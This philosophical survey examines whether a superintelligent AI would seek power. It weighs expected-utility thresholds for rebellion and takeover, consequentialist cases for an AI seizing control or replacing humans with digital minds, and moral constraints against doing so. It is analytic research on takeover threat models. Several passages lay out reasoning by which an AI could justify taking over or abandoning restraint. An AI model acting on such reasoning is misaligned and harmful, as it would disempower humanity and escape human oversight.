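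The same goes for a superintelligence. Almost any goal gives it a reason to acquire enormous resources rather than none, but it will rarely have to choose between only those two options. Sharadin suggests that we could prevent such choices by guaranteeing every agent a moderate income. A reason to acquire enormous rather than moderate resources would be much more worrying, but many goals don't provide one. A dollar is as good as a million dollars for buying a stick of gum, and someone who wants to belong to the middle class has a reason to avoid great wealth.

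Bostrom could answer that even an easy goal leaves room for improvement, since an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips can keep recounting them. But a tiny improvement rarely justifies a gamble. An agent with a moderate income might have a 99.9 per cent chance of achieving its goal. If winning a rebellion would make success certain and losing would halve its chances, the agent should rebel only if it is more than 99.8 per cent sure of winning.

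Goals such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible are harder for Sharadin's argument to handle, since an agent with such a goal can always use more resources. He replies that enormous resources would help, but that trying to get them may be less effective than trying to get moderate ones, because it is harder and can fail disastrously. This is the same point as in the billionaire example, and it holds as long as failure is likely enough, but an agent that could take over safely would not have this reason to settle for moderate resources.

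Sharadin also considers the view that an act promotes a goal if it brings the world closer to what the agent wants. Counting one more grain of sand does this for an agent that wants to count them all, while acquiring another dollar does not. But on this view, a carpenter who buys a saw doesn't promote her goal of making a table, since no more of the table exists than before. This example seems to give more reason to reject the view than to stop worrying about power. Sharadin notes that the view's supporters usually combine it with one based on probability.

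So his argument shows that a machine's reason to seek power depends on its goals and alternatives, as the calculation about gambles also implies. It doesn't show that a superintelligence would be safe.

### Whether goals are like random draws

Bostrom's critics and defenders often assume that we can treat an unknown goal as if it were picked at random. But developers aim at particular goals, and Thorstad insists that anyone who thinks they are likely to miss must argue for that separately.

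Gallow grants the assumption for the sake of argument, but his version treats the desirability of each world as independent of the others. Even if we knew that an agent loved a world with a trillion paperclips, we would have no evidence about whether it would like a world with a trillion and one. An agent that simply wanted more paperclips would be extremely unlikely under this version. Yet energy is useful largely because agents tend to want more or less of something, and energy helps them change the amount. Gallow's failure to find a general bias towards resources is therefore weaker evidence about agents whose goals follow a recognisable pattern.

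Tarsney doesn't assume independence, and he says he hasn't shown that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random. The systems might predictably be averse to power, or have goals good enough for their power to be harmless. He suggests that, without further information, an agent is as likely to be attracted to power for its own sake as to be averse to it, so the two possibilities may roughly balance. Developers who train their systems to respect human control are trying to make aversion more likely.

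### Whether agents maximise expected utility

The calculation about gambles also assumes that an agent attaches a number to every outcome and maximises the expected total. People often defend this assumption with a "money pump", a series of trades that exploits circular preferences like those of Omohundro's driver. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* gives the example of someone who pays a little for each swap between three fruits and ends up with the fruit he started with. According to the argument, an advanced AI wouldn't let this happen, so it must maximise expected utility.

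Thornley (2023) thinks this goes much too far. He writes in *There are no coherence theorems* that, for about fifteen years, people working on AI safety have cited theorems supposed to prove that any agent we can't represent as maximising expected utility is liable to choose a strategy that is worse, by its own standards, than another it could have chosen. He argues that no such theorems exist.

One difficulty is that preferences can have gaps without going in circles. Suppose an agent prefers a job in Rome with a bonus to the same job without one, but has no preference between either of these and a job in Oslo. This isn't ordinary indifference, because an agent indifferent between Oslo and Rome without the bonus would prefer Rome with the bonus to Oslo. We can't represent these preferences by giving each job a single utility, since any two numbers are either equal or ranked. The agent might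 swap Rome with the bonus for Oslo, then Oslo for Rome without it, and so lose the bonus. But it can avoid this loss without filling the gap, by refusing any option it likes less than one it has already turned down.

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, Bales also criticises the step from avoiding exploitation to maximising expected utility. Tarsney shares these doubts, but he assumes expected utility maximisation in his proofs because it is the standard account of instrumental rationality in AI research.

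If the critics are right, some advanced agents may not assign a definite value to a quiet life, so there would be no exact chance of success at which they would start to seek power. An agent that is content with a good enough outcome may also refuse a gamble that a maximiser would accept. But these doubts do less to undermine the claim that power is useful, since even an agent with gaps in its preferences needs electricity to make paperclips.

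Researchers can also examine the assumption directly. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes testing AI models with representation theorems, which prove that an agent's choices obey certain rules if and only if some objective would explain them. A model that passed would act as if it had a definite objective, and researchers would learn more from studying that objective than from picking one at random. Still, a model could choose consistently between small bets in a laboratory and behave differently if it had a chance to take over.

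### Even odds

Gallow stresses that an agent can be more likely to do one thing than another without being likely to do either. Someone asked to name a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither. Similarly, a machine might be more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening and still be very unlikely to do either.

Tarsney replies that when the stakes are this high, the exact probabilities hardly matter. A 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligence would seek power would be more than enough to worry about. Gallow's own result gives that figure for an agent with random desires and two options, one of which is to seize power. He also proves that in a one-off decision between n acts, such an agent has at least a 1 in 2^(n−1) chance of choosing any given act, which is 25 per cent with three acts and 12.5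 per cent with four.

These figures are no more reliable than the assumption of random desires. With twenty acts, the guaranteed minimum falls to about one in half a million, although the true chance could be much higher. The number of options an agent has isn't fixed, since we can count "do something harmless" as one act or as thousands. Tarsney accepts that a useful estimate would need to account for a realistic distribution of goals and the drawbacks and risks of pursuing power.

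Carlsmith's argument requires only that some of the systems people build have goals bad enough, and opportunities good enough, to make seeking power worthwhile. The goals needn't be random. Thorstad replies that small errors in those goals wouldn't be enough. A machine that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would have the wrong goals, but it wouldn't enslave humanity to get people to drink more. It would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or care so much about something else that this outweighed its concern for us. He thinks broad training makes such extreme errors less likely, and cites the moral understanding of language models as evidence.

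The size of the error matters because concern for people lowers the value of taking power from them. In the example where living quietly was worth 0.6 and power 0.95, subtracting 0.4 for the harm to humanity would reduce the value of power to 0.55, and the agent would never try to take it. Subtracting 0.1 would reduce it to 0.85, and the agent would try if its chance of success was above two thirds.

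In a later essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith asks what would make an attempted takeover rational from an AI's own point of view. The AI would have to be capable of planning, have the right kind of motives and find that its overall incentives favoured the attempt. It would also have to see a realistic chance of success. An agent that needs at least a 59 per cent chance of success but has only a 20 per cent chance won't attempt a takeover, and will behave much as a harmless agent would. If its chance later rises to 70 per cent, it will try to take over, although its goals haven't changed.

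## Would a consequentialist agent seek power, and for what?

Even a perfectly moral agent might not be perfectly safe. An agent that cares about people finds it less attractive to take power from them, because it weighs the harm to them. But a consequentialist agent also weighs the good it could do with that power, which could be much greater than the harm.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides classic utilitarianism into eleven claims, and notes that philosophers can consistently accept some and reject others. Three ideas matter most to whether a consequentialist agent would seek power: a ranking of outcomes from worse to better, impartiality about whose good counts, and a duty to bring about the best outcome one can.

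### What each part adds

An agent that acts on a ranking of outcomes has a goal, so power is useful to it for the same reasons it is useful to other agents, though how useful depends on the ranking. A total utilitarian, who ranks outcomes by the sum of well-being in them, would gain a great deal from controlling mines and governments, because more resources can nearly always support more well-being. Such control would be of little use to an agent that thought the best outcome was for nobody to interfere with anybody else.

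Impartiality makes this desire for resources much harder to satisfy. Someone who wants money for herself gets less and less from each extra pound, because the first pounds buy food and the millionth buys a slightly better sofa. An agent that wants everyone to do well can spend the millionth pound on food for somebody else. The good it can do keeps rising roughly in proportion to its resources until there are no more lives it can improve or create with as few resources. Impartiality also removes some of the drawbacks that keep most people from pursuing power. Gallow would rather have his time than a billion dollars, but an impartial agent gives its own time and comfort no more weight than a stranger's.

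A consequentialist agent needn't be cold. *The Alienation Objection*, an article on a website about utilitarianism, considers the complaint that utilitarians care about an abstract total instead of about people. One reply is that utilitarians can be motivated by direct concern for particular people. An agent that loved every person individually and equally would still sacrifice one to save five, because it would love the five as well.

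An agent with a duty to maximise the good has an obligation to seek power, not just a reason to, if doing so would do the most good. According to classic utilitarianism, it is wrong to spend $100 on new shoes if giving the money to charity would do more good. Most people think buying the shoes is permissible, even when a charity could use the money to save a life. Similarly, a maximiser has to ask whether it would run the world better than others do, though most people think they may leave that to others.

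Suppose an agent can do one unit of good with the resources it has. If it seized power, it would have a million times as much and could do a million units of good. If it tried and failed, it would do no good at all. Where p is the probability of success, trying is better than not trying when

p × 1,000,000 + (1 − p) × 0 > 1

so a chance just above one in a million is enough. The agent would have a duty to make an attempt that was almost certain to fail.

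This result is sensitive to the numbers. If a failed attempt started a war that did 1,000 units of harm, the chance of success would have to be above one in a thousand. The same threshold applies if failure does no such harm but value rises only with the square root of resources, since a million times the resources would then do only a thousand times as much good.

The decision depends even more on what would happen to the resources if the agent didn't take them. The example assumes that they would do no good. If other people would use them to do 900,000 units of good, and a failed attempt would destroy everything, the agent should try only if its chance of success is above 90 per cent. But if failure would leave those people unharmed and nothing else would be lost, any chance of success would justify the attempt.

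These calculations use expected consequences, whereas classic utilitarians judged acts by their actual consequences. The encyclopedia illustrates the difference with Alice, who buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home, but the bus crashes and kills the teenager. By the classic standard, Alice acted wrongly, although nobody would blame her. An agent whose bid for power failed would likewise have acted wrongly, however good its chances had been. But it couldn't know this in advance, so it would still have to decide by its estimates.

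### Giving way to someone better

Consequentialists usually hold that the value of an outcome doesn't depend on who brings it about. A consequentialist agent wants the best outcome, so it should hand power to anyone who would use it better, and should let its developers switch it off if they have a better replacement. Two such agents that agree about the facts and about which outcomes are best have nothing to fight over, unlike two dictators who each want to rule the same country.

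Unlike an ordinarily ambitious person, a consequentialist agent would give up power to anyone it expected to advance its goals better. The paperclip agent would also give way to a rival that would make more paperclips, so yielding isn't a sign of modesty. A utilitarian would yield to a more capable utilitarian, but it would have less reason to yield to an elected government that put its own citizens first. A superintelligence might seldom meet anyone it expected to do better than itself.

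### Consequentialists who don't calculate

Most utilitarians treat their principle as a criterion for which acts are right, not as a decision procedure for agents to consciously follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains this by comparison with golfers, who don't calculate physical forces before each shot, although those forces determine where the ball goes. Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick all denied that people should calculate before every act.

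Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and Morality*, gives the best-known account of how this can work. A "subjective" consequentialist tries at every choice to work out which act would do the most good. An "objective" consequentialist holds only that the right act is the one that would in fact do the most good, however the agent arrives at it. Railton's "sophisticated" consequentialist wants to live by the objective standard and uses whatever habits of thought achieve this. He illustrates a similar approach to happiness with a tennis player who is so obsessed with winning that he plays badly, and who wins more once he learns to love the game for its own sake.

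Railton's example of a sophisticated consequentialist is Juan, who looks after his wife because he loves her. When a friend asks about the needier people he could help, Juan answers that the world is better when people can have marriages like his. He doesn't think about this when he does things for her, but he would live differently if he stopped believing it.

In a more extreme case, an all-knowing demon punishes humanity whenever people don't follow Kant's ethics. Consequentialists would then have good reason to become Kantians, and perhaps even to erase consequentialism from human memory. Railton thinks this wouldn't refute consequentialism, because a theory can be true even if believing it has terrible results.

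A sophisticated agent might therefore do the most good by firmly refusing to seize power, without weighing the benefits each time. Railton argues similarly about emergencies. Someone who has trained himself to help at once will sometimes make a mistake that a moment's thought would have prevented, but he would do worse overall if he always stopped to think. Hooker, in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, also argues that consequentialists should recommend making moral decisions mainly by rules.

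Suppose an agent calculates on ten occasions that it should seize power, and is right on two of them. Each correct seizure would gain 100 units of good, and each mistaken one would lose 50. If the agent acts on its calculations every time, the result is 2 × 100 − 8 × 50, a loss of 200. If it always refuses, it loses nothing. The agent should therefore adopt a policy of refusing, even though seizing power would have been best on two of the occasions.

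The argument is weaker for a superintelligence. Railton relies on firm habits because people have limited control over their own characters and are prone to errors of perception and reasoning. If the agent's calculations were correct five times out of ten, acting on them would gain 250, and the policy of refusing would be a mistake. Sidgwick suggested that an elite who were better at calculating might use the utilitarian principle directly and keep this from everyone else. A superintelligence would have better reason than any human to think it belonged to such an elite. Just as Juan would change his life if he stopped thinking it defensible, the machine would give up its habit of refusing if it became convinced that the habit did more harm than good.

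The habit of refusing power is also awkward for a consequentialist agent. On Railton's view, an act can come from the best habits an agent could have and still be wrong, so an agent that refused power it would have used well would act wrongly by its own theory. Hooker thinks it can be problematic to tell people to decide by rules while denying that rules help to determine what is right. Rule-consequentialists avoid this problem because, on a common version of their view, an act is wrong if it breaks one of the rules whose general acceptance would have the best results. A rule that let people seize power whenever they felt sure they would do good with it would encourage coups and leave everyone afraid, so a seizure could be wrong even if it turned out well.

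Critics ask why other people's likely mistakes should make an act wrong for someone who knows that he isn't mistaken. One answer is that it is arrogant to think oneself less prone to error than others. This is a good reply to a politician, but a superintelligence might really be less prone to error. Railton instead rejects rule-consequentialism because following the ideal rules could be disastrous if nobody else accepted them.

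### Doubt, bargains and doing enough

An agent that concludes it should take over has to consider how often such conclusions are correct. Suppose a takeover would be for the best in only one case in a thousand, and the agent approves all of these but also 5 per cent of the rest. In 100,000 cases, it would approve 100 good takeovers and 4,995 bad ones, so only about 2 per cent of its approvals would be correct. If it approved only one in 100,000 of the bad ones, about 99 per cent would be correct. Doubt is therefore a strong reason for restraint in an agent with ordinary judgement, but a much weaker one in an agent whose great confidence in its judgement is well founded.

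Even a 2 per cent chance that the agent is right might justify a takeover if a good one would gain a million units of value and a bad one would lose only a few. Doubt is a strong reason against a takeover only when a mistake would do great harm, for example by ruining a future that other people would have used well.

Bargaining can also be better than fighting. Suppose two equally strong agents value resources in proportion to their amount, and neither values what the other would do with them. If a war would destroy a tenth of the resources, each agent can expect 45 per cent (0.5 × 0.9) from fighting, so both do better by agreeing to half. But an agent with a 95 per cent chance of winning can expect 85.5 per cent from a war, and has no reason to accept less. Unless the stronger agent cares about the weaker one, cooperation protects the weaker one only to the extent that it can still reduce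 what the stronger one would gain from fighting.

Some consequentialists drop the duty to maximise. Satisficing consequentialists say that we ought to do enough good, and progressive consequentialists say that we ought to make the world better than it would be if we did nothing. On either view, an agent that already does useful work needn't try to take over, but a successful takeover might also do enough good to be permitted. Scalar consequentialists only rank acts as better or worse, and would still rank a beneficial takeover above not seeking power. None of these theories gives an agent that wants to do as much good as it can a reason to refuse power.

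### What the power would be for

What an agent would do with power depends on how it ranks outcomes. Negative utilitarians count only what is bad, such as pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that their view seems to imply that a government should painlessly kill everyone it can, since the dead feel no pain. Railton thinks several things are good in themselves, including happiness, knowledge, respect and autonomy. If autonomy is one of these goods, a takeover that left people without control over their lives would destroy something valuable even if it made them happier. A large enough gain in the other goods could still outweigh that loss.

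Total utilitarians would direct resources to whichever beings can turn them into the most well-being. In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined "utility monsters", which gain far more from any sacrifice than others lose by making it. He objected that utilitarianism seems to require that "we all be sacrificed in the monster's maw".

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that advanced AI could create "super-beneficiaries", beings that are superhumanly efficient at getting well-being from resources. A conscious computer program could be copied in moments, like any software, and might cost little to run. In their example, the energy that supports one human for a month could support ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life for the same energy. A digital mind might also think thousands of times faster than a human, and so have thousands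 of years of experience in one calendar year.

A digital mind might also enjoy those years more. Evolution gave us pleasure and pain because they affected how we behaved, and boredom soon dulls most pleasures. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that our worst pains are probably more intense than our best pleasures because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of having more offspring, while no single meal matters nearly as much. A digital mind's designers could give it pleasures as intense as the pain of the worst torture.

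Other theories of well-being lead to similar results. If well-being consists in getting what one wants, designers could make minds that want only for there to be at least fourteen stars. If it consists in achievement and friendship, a tireless mind might have far more of both.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a forum post, points out that the paper defines a super-beneficiary as an individual but counts rapid copying as a way to create one. Together, a trillion modestly happy programs would outweigh humanity, although none of them would be a utility monster. The distinction matters to anyone who thinks that many small benefits can't outweigh a great loss to one person, but not to a total utilitarian, who only adds up the well-being.

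Some consequentialists think we have no reason to create happy people, only to make existing people happy. On this view, we have no duty to create super-beneficiaries, and we may have a duty not to if they would harm people who already exist. Shulman and Bostrom reply that the strict version of this view also implies that we have no reason to protect future generations from climate change. The view would also stop protecting humans once super-beneficiaries existed, because their happiness would then count too. Shulman and Bostrom write that, on a simple utilitarian view, we ought to give super-beneficiaries everything and let humanity perish once we are no longer useful.

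They think non-utilitarians face the problem too. If digital minds had equal rights to a basic income, rapid copying could drive everyone's share below what a human needs to live. If digital minds had equal votes, they would soon be a large majority.

Super-beneficiaries also lower the chance of success an agent would need to justify seizing power. In the earlier case, the agent needed a 90 per cent chance because other people would have used the resources almost as well. If the agent could instead fill the world with minds that get a thousand times as much well-being from the same resources, people who kept the resources for human use would do only a thousandth as much good, so the agent would need only a one-in-a-thousand chance. Its willingness to give way to anyone better would no longer protect humans who wanted to use the world for themselves.

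### One part in ten thousand

Shulman and Bostrom recommend a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99 per cent of resources and humans get 0.01 per cent. A total utilitarian would consider this about 99.99 per cent as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. They think it may also be more than 90 per cent as good for humans as keeping everything, because digital minds would make the world so rich. If future resources were a trillion times greater than today's, 0.01 per cent of them would be a hundred million times what we have now.

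They give several reasons to prefer this arrangement before anyone knows who will prevail. It insures against either side's moral view being wrong, respects the variety of views people hold, and reduces the incentive to fight. A total utilitarian should agree to it if it makes a good outcome even slightly more likely. For instance, if offering humans a 0.01 per cent share raises the chance of success from 90 to 90.01 per cent, the expected value rises from 0.9 to 0.9001 × 0.9999, just above 0.9.

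But once an agent had secure power and was sure that total utilitarianism was true, it would no longer have these reasons. In the example where power was worth a million units, 0.01 per cent is worth 100 units, a hundred times as much good as the agent could do before it took over. A strict maximiser would want to take back that 0.01 per cent. Shulman and Bostrom recognise that such an agreement is harder to keep than to describe, and suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that want to uphold it. That would mean giving those minds some motive besides maximising total well-being, or making sure that breaking the agreement would never increase it.

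### Hong's argument that other theories do no better

Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, argues that if only well-being has value, the standard alternatives to maximizing total well-being don't avoid this result either. He supposes that the resources that support one happy human could support ten super-beneficiaries, each with a hundred times as much well-being.

Start with 100 humans who each have a well-being of 1, and replace one of them with ten super-beneficiaries. Three common ways of ranking populations all count this as an improvement:

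| Ranking | 100 humans | 99 humans and 10 super-beneficiaries |
|---|---|---|
| Total well-being | 100 | 99 + 1,000 = 1,099 |
| Average well-being | 1 | 1,099 / 109 ≈ 10.1 |
| Sum of square roots | 100 | 99 + 10 × √100 = 199 |

The last row is an example of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to those who are worse off. Prioritarianism makes the improvement smaller but doesn't reverse it. The same reasoning applies to each remaining human. If each replacement makes the world better, and "better than" carries over from one step to the next, the best world has no humans in it.

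Hong finds one standard view that resists this. On that view, one outcome can be better or worse than another only if it is better or worse for somebody in particular. He argues that, to be consistent, its supporters must say that we can't compare any two populations made up of different individuals, which he considers a serious drawback.

His own solution, group prioritarianism, gives priority to worse-off groups instead of worse-off individuals. He illustrates the idea with a choice between protecting a habitat for the last polar bears and building a shopping mall that would produce more total well-being for humans. Many people would save the bears, and Hong explains this as fairness to a group that has little. The value of a population is

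O = g(W_s) + g(W_h)

where W_s is the total well-being of the super-beneficiaries, W_h is the total well-being of humans, and g is a function that rises more and more slowly as well-being increases. When the super-beneficiaries already have an enormous amount, a little more adds almost nothing, whereas the same resources would add a great deal if they went to humans.

If g is the square root and super-beneficiaries are a thousand times as efficient as humans, the best division gives humans about 0.1 per cent of resources. If they are ten thousand times as efficient, humans get 0.01 per cent, which is Shulman and Bostrom's figure. If g is the logarithm, humans get half, however efficient the super-beneficiaries are.

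The theory depends heavily on what counts as a group. If each person is a separate group, it becomes ordinary prioritarianism, and if everyone belongs to a single group, it can become total utilitarianism. Hong suggests that a group should count only if membership helps to explain large differences in well-being. Even then, the theory apparently implies that a society with a total well-being of 1,000 could improve by slightly oppressing bald people. This would create two groups with about 500 each, and √500 + √500 is about 45, while √1,000 is about 32.

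To block this, Hong says we can't compare populations that contain different groups. This has odd results of its own. Creating a group through oppression no longer makes the world better, but it doesn't make it worse either. And we can't compare a world of humans alone with one that humans share with super-beneficiaries.

Hong says he takes it as given that sacrificing humanity would be wrong, and looks for a theory that fits. That is a reasonable method in ethics, but a theory chosen this way gives little independent support for humanity's survival. The theory also doesn't remove the reason to seek power, because an agent that accepted the square-root version would want humans to have 0.1 per cent of resources and might take control to reduce their share to that.

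Hong also sets aside doubts about whether AI systems can have well-being at all. But even if there is only a 1 per cent chance that digital minds can be happy, their expected efficiency at producing well-being is ten times ours if happy digital minds would be a thousand times as efficient as humans. An agent that maximised expected total well-being would then favour them unless it gave enough weight to the chance that they would suffer.

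### The dispute over utilitarians at AI companies

In September 2026, AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* used this argument to accuse influential staff at the leading AI companies. It argues that total utilitarianism is common among them and could lead them to put humanity's survival at risk. According to the essay, Shulman and Bostrom's compromise reveals utilitarians' priorities, because those forced to choose between humans and AIs would almost certainly choose the AIs.

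The essay's main concern is a choice between protecting humanity and keeping open the possibility of vast numbers of happy AIs. It doesn't claim that anyone at these companies wants humans to die out. Suppose the public voted to limit AI's power and keep humans in charge. Utilitarians who expected AIs to govern better might see this as a terrible waste and release an AI capable of taking control. The essay calls for the government to block such influence. It also recommends "Eigenism", the theory that we should care about others in proportion to how closely connected we are to them.

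The essay's evidence about people is weaker than its argument about the theory. It points to friendships, marriages and careers that link staff at AI companies to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, but these links don't show what someone would do when faced with a choice like this. The essay also cites the AI researcher Andrew Critch's estimate that about 10 per cent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI would be morally superior. This is one person's estimate, and the people it counts may not all be utilitarians.

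Several replies appear in *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, an online discussion that attributes the essay to Dan Hendrycks. One participant points out that effective altruists are almost obsessed with preventing human extinction. Utilitarians can want humans to stay in control because AIs might not be conscious, might suffer, or might not create a flourishing future. Another participant argues that even someone who wanted a universe of happy AIs would need to work out how to give AI the right goals, because an AI with the wrong ones wouldn't aim at anyone's well-being.

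These are good reasons for a utilitarian to oppose a takeover now, but most of them depend on facts that could change. If it became clear that digital minds were conscious, happy and well governed, a total utilitarian would need other reasons to keep humans in charge. So although the essay may exaggerate the danger from utilitarians, it is right that their theory doesn't guarantee humanity's future.

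Some participants in the discussion also defend impartiality itself. One complains that the essay treats impartiality as refuted because people dislike where it leads, and points out that slave owners would have disliked its implications for slavery. Another objects that weighting concern by connection could justify racism and sexism, and says that the paper on Eigenism gives a family dog about three-quarters of the moral weight of all strangers from different cultures combined. Utilitarians can fairly ask how partiality towards humans differs from prejudices we now reject. Their critics can answer that people lose a privilege when they give up those prejudices, but could lose their existence if they give up partiality towards humans.

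### If consequentialism is the moral truth

The conclusion of Häggström's argument from moral realism is that a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally. Even if that is true, it is reassuring only if acting morally is good for us. If total utilitarianism is the true morality, a machine that discovered it and was motivated by it would have a reason to gain as many resources as it could, whatever it wanted before.

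The effect of moral knowledge therefore depends on the agent's original goal. The paperclip agent already wants everything it can get, so becoming a utilitarian would mainly change what it did with its power. That would probably be better for humans, at least until it found beings that could turn resources into happiness more efficiently than humans do. But a robot that wants only to look after one garden has little use for power beyond what it needs to protect the garden. If moral knowledge made it a total utilitarian, it would start to care about every being its actions could affect, and a harmless agent would then have a strong reason to seek power.

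Adelstein's estimate that moral knowledge has about an even chance of making machines moral looked like good news, because it halved the risk of disaster. That calculation assumed that moral machines are safe. Let p be the chance that a superintelligence would be moral, q the chance of disaster for humanity if it isn't, and r the chance of disaster if it is. The total risk is

(1 − p) × q + p × r

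If p is one half and q is 20 per cent, the risk is 10 per cent when r is zero, 20 per cent when r is 20 per cent, and 30 per cent when r is 40 per cent. In the second case, the machine's morality makes no difference to the risk. A consequentialist might object to the word "disaster", since the world would contain more well-being than before, but the humans would still have lost their future.

According to AI Frontiers, Adelstein supports handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs" because he thinks they are more likely than humans to answer important moral questions correctly. If he is right about their abilities, and consequentialism is true, such AIs might agree that they should have control. They might also conclude that they shouldn't wait for us to offer it, unless morality forbids them to take it.

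## Can moral constraints stop an agent from seeking power?

An agent with a moral constraint against coercion might refuse to stage a coup even if it saw that the coup would make the world better by letting it cure every disease. A consequentialist could adopt the same refusal as a habit, but would have to give up the habit if it did more harm than good. Philosophers call a theory deontological if its duties don't rest mainly on how good the consequences are.

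In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith describes a constraint as a question that an agent asks about an act. An agent that won't lie asks whether an act would involve lying and, if so, doesn't do it. The agent rules out the forbidden options and chooses among the rest based on whatever else it cares about.

Suppose the paperclip agent could steal a factory and make 1,000 paperclips, or buy a smaller one and make 600. A filter against theft removes the first option, so the agent buys the smaller factory. A constraint can also work as a weight, like the moral motive that made deadly plans less attractive without ruling them out. If the agent subtracts 500 from the value of any theft, it still buys the smaller factory, but it would steal one that could make 10,000 paperclips.

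Either kind of constraint lets an agent recognize what would be best without pursuing it. *Absolutist AI* (2023) considers training a machine to believe that humans are worth more than any number of super-beneficiaries, so that it wouldn't want to replace us. If that belief is false, its builders would be deliberately misleading a very capable machine, which the paper warns against. A machine with a constraint against killing could accept that replacing us would increase well-being and still not do it.

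### Never coercing and minimising coercion

Suppose a gang is about to force five people out of their homes, and a machine can prevent this only by threatening the gang leader's innocent sister. If the machine wants as little coercion in the world as possible, it will threaten her. If it has a constraint against coercing anyone, it won't. It might also face a choice about its own conduct, in which coercing one person today would stop it from coercing five tomorrow. The answers depend on what exactly it cares about:

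| What the agent cares about | Coerce one to stop others coercing five? | Coerce one today to stop itself coercing five tomorrow? |
|---|---|---|
| Minimising all coercion | Yes | Yes |
| Minimising its own coercion over time | No | Yes |
| Not coercing anyone now | No | No |

An agent that wants to minimise all coercion has a strong reason to seek power, since a ruler who watched everyone could prevent much of it. An agent that wants to minimise its own coercion over time has a reason to overpower anyone who might reprogram it to coerce people. Only the agent in the last row of the table has no such reason.

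An agent that refuses to commit one act of coercion to prevent five can seem irrational, because five acts of coercion seem worse than one. Philosophers call this the paradox of deontology. According to D'Alessandro's *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, the most popular answer is that constraints are agent-relative, meaning they specify what each agent should do, not how the world as a whole should be.

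### Constraints as preferences about outcomes

We can describe a constrained agent as a maximiser if we count its own acts as part of the outcome. Let N be the number of people anyone coerces, and let C be 1 if the agent coerces someone today and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the agent maximises

U = −N − 1,000 × C

Threatening the sister scores −1 − 1,000, or −1,001, and refusing scores −5, so the agent refuses. Philosophers call this kind of redescription "consequentialising".

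The redescription has to count only today's coercion. If C instead counted every act of coercion the agent ever commits, one act today would lower utility by 1,000 and five tomorrow would lower it by 5,000, so the agent would coerce someone today to avoid the five. To describe an agent that never coerces anyone, we need a new utility function each day that penalises coercion on that day. Carlsmith doesn't think this makes the agent incoherent, since its preferences at any one time can be consistent and the coherence theorems don't involve time. He adds that even if such an agent could lose money in a clever series of trades, the loss might be too small to matter. People who want to succeed usually benefit more from a class in public speaking than from making their preferences immune to such trades.

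Consequentialising makes it easier to say that every rational agent is a maximiser, but the claim then tells us much less. A conqueror and someone who would never take power by force can both maximise expected utility. To predict that an agent will seek power, we need to know that it cares mainly about what happens, not about what it does. Peli Grietzer's *After Orthogonality* (2026), an essay in the online magazine The Gradient, proposes a rough test. We take a complete history of the world and change only whether the agent performs the act it is considering. If this makes little difference to how the agent values that history, the agent is a consequentialist in the sense that matters for predictions.

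Tarsney leaves preferences about one's own acts out of his theorems. If agents can have an arbitrarily strong aversion to seeking power, we can't be certain that an agent will choose any particular kind of power, so no power is absolutely convergent. His weaker claims might still hold if, as he suggests, attraction and aversion to power are equally likely. Suppose having more power is worth 0.1 to an agent, and its feeling about seeking power is equally likely to add any amount between −1 and 1. The agent will seek power if that amount is above −0.1, which has a probability of 55 per cent, compared with 100 per cent if it had no such feeling.

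### How strict a constraint should be

If an absolute constraint forbids a machine from taking any chance of seriously harming someone, the machine can do almost nothing, because almost every act carries some tiny chance of such harm. Its designers could instead permit any act whose chance of serious harm is at most one in a thousand. D'Alessandro objects that any such threshold is arbitrary, and that it doesn't help the machine choose between two forbidden acts. If the machine had to cause either a thousand deaths or human extinction, it would need some way to rank extinction as worse. Small risks also add up. If a machine performed a thousand independent acts, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of serious harm, the chance that at least one caused such harm would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent.

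Carlsmith expects a machine with an absolute rule against lying to become obsessed with the chance that something it says counts as a lie. He therefore favours constraints with a large but limited weight. If the weight is too small, the machine will lie when it has enough to gain, and if it is too large, the machine will be too cautious to be useful. But a limited weight can't restrain an agent with unlimited ambitions. In the earlier example, seizing power was worth a million units of good to a total utilitarian, so a penalty of 100,000 units would hardly have affected its decision.

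### How standard deontology could lead to extinction

D'Alessandro argues that an AI could follow a deontological theory and still be very dangerous. Deontology seems a natural source of moral rules for an AI because it is popular with professional ethicists and many versions include strong rules against harming people. D'Alessandro calls an AI morally aligned if plausible moral rules largely guide what it does, and safe if it doesn't unduly harm or endanger people. Some AIs are safe but not morally aligned, like a dishonest, abusive chatbot that can talk only to a few researchers who know to ignore its insults. He is more worried about morally aligned AIs that are unsafe.

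Few deontologists now think it is wrong to kill one innocent person even to save a million. Many hold that the reasons against harming people are much stronger than the reasons for benefiting them, but not infinitely stronger. D'Alessandro shows how this harm-benefit asymmetry can lead to the conclusion that nobody should have children:

- Having a child brings into existence someone who will feel both pain and pleasure.
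- Causing pain is a way of harming someone, and causing pleasure is a way of benefiting them.
- It is wrong to harm someone unless the benefits are dramatically greater than the harms.
- The benefits of being born are not dramatically greater than the harms.
- So it is wrong to have children.

Suppose harms count ten times as much as benefits. A life with 50 units of pleasure and 10 of pain seems well worth living, but the pain would count as 100, so creating that life would be wrong. The philosopher David Benatar reached a similar conclusion by arguing that most lives are very bad, but this argument doesn't depend on that claim.

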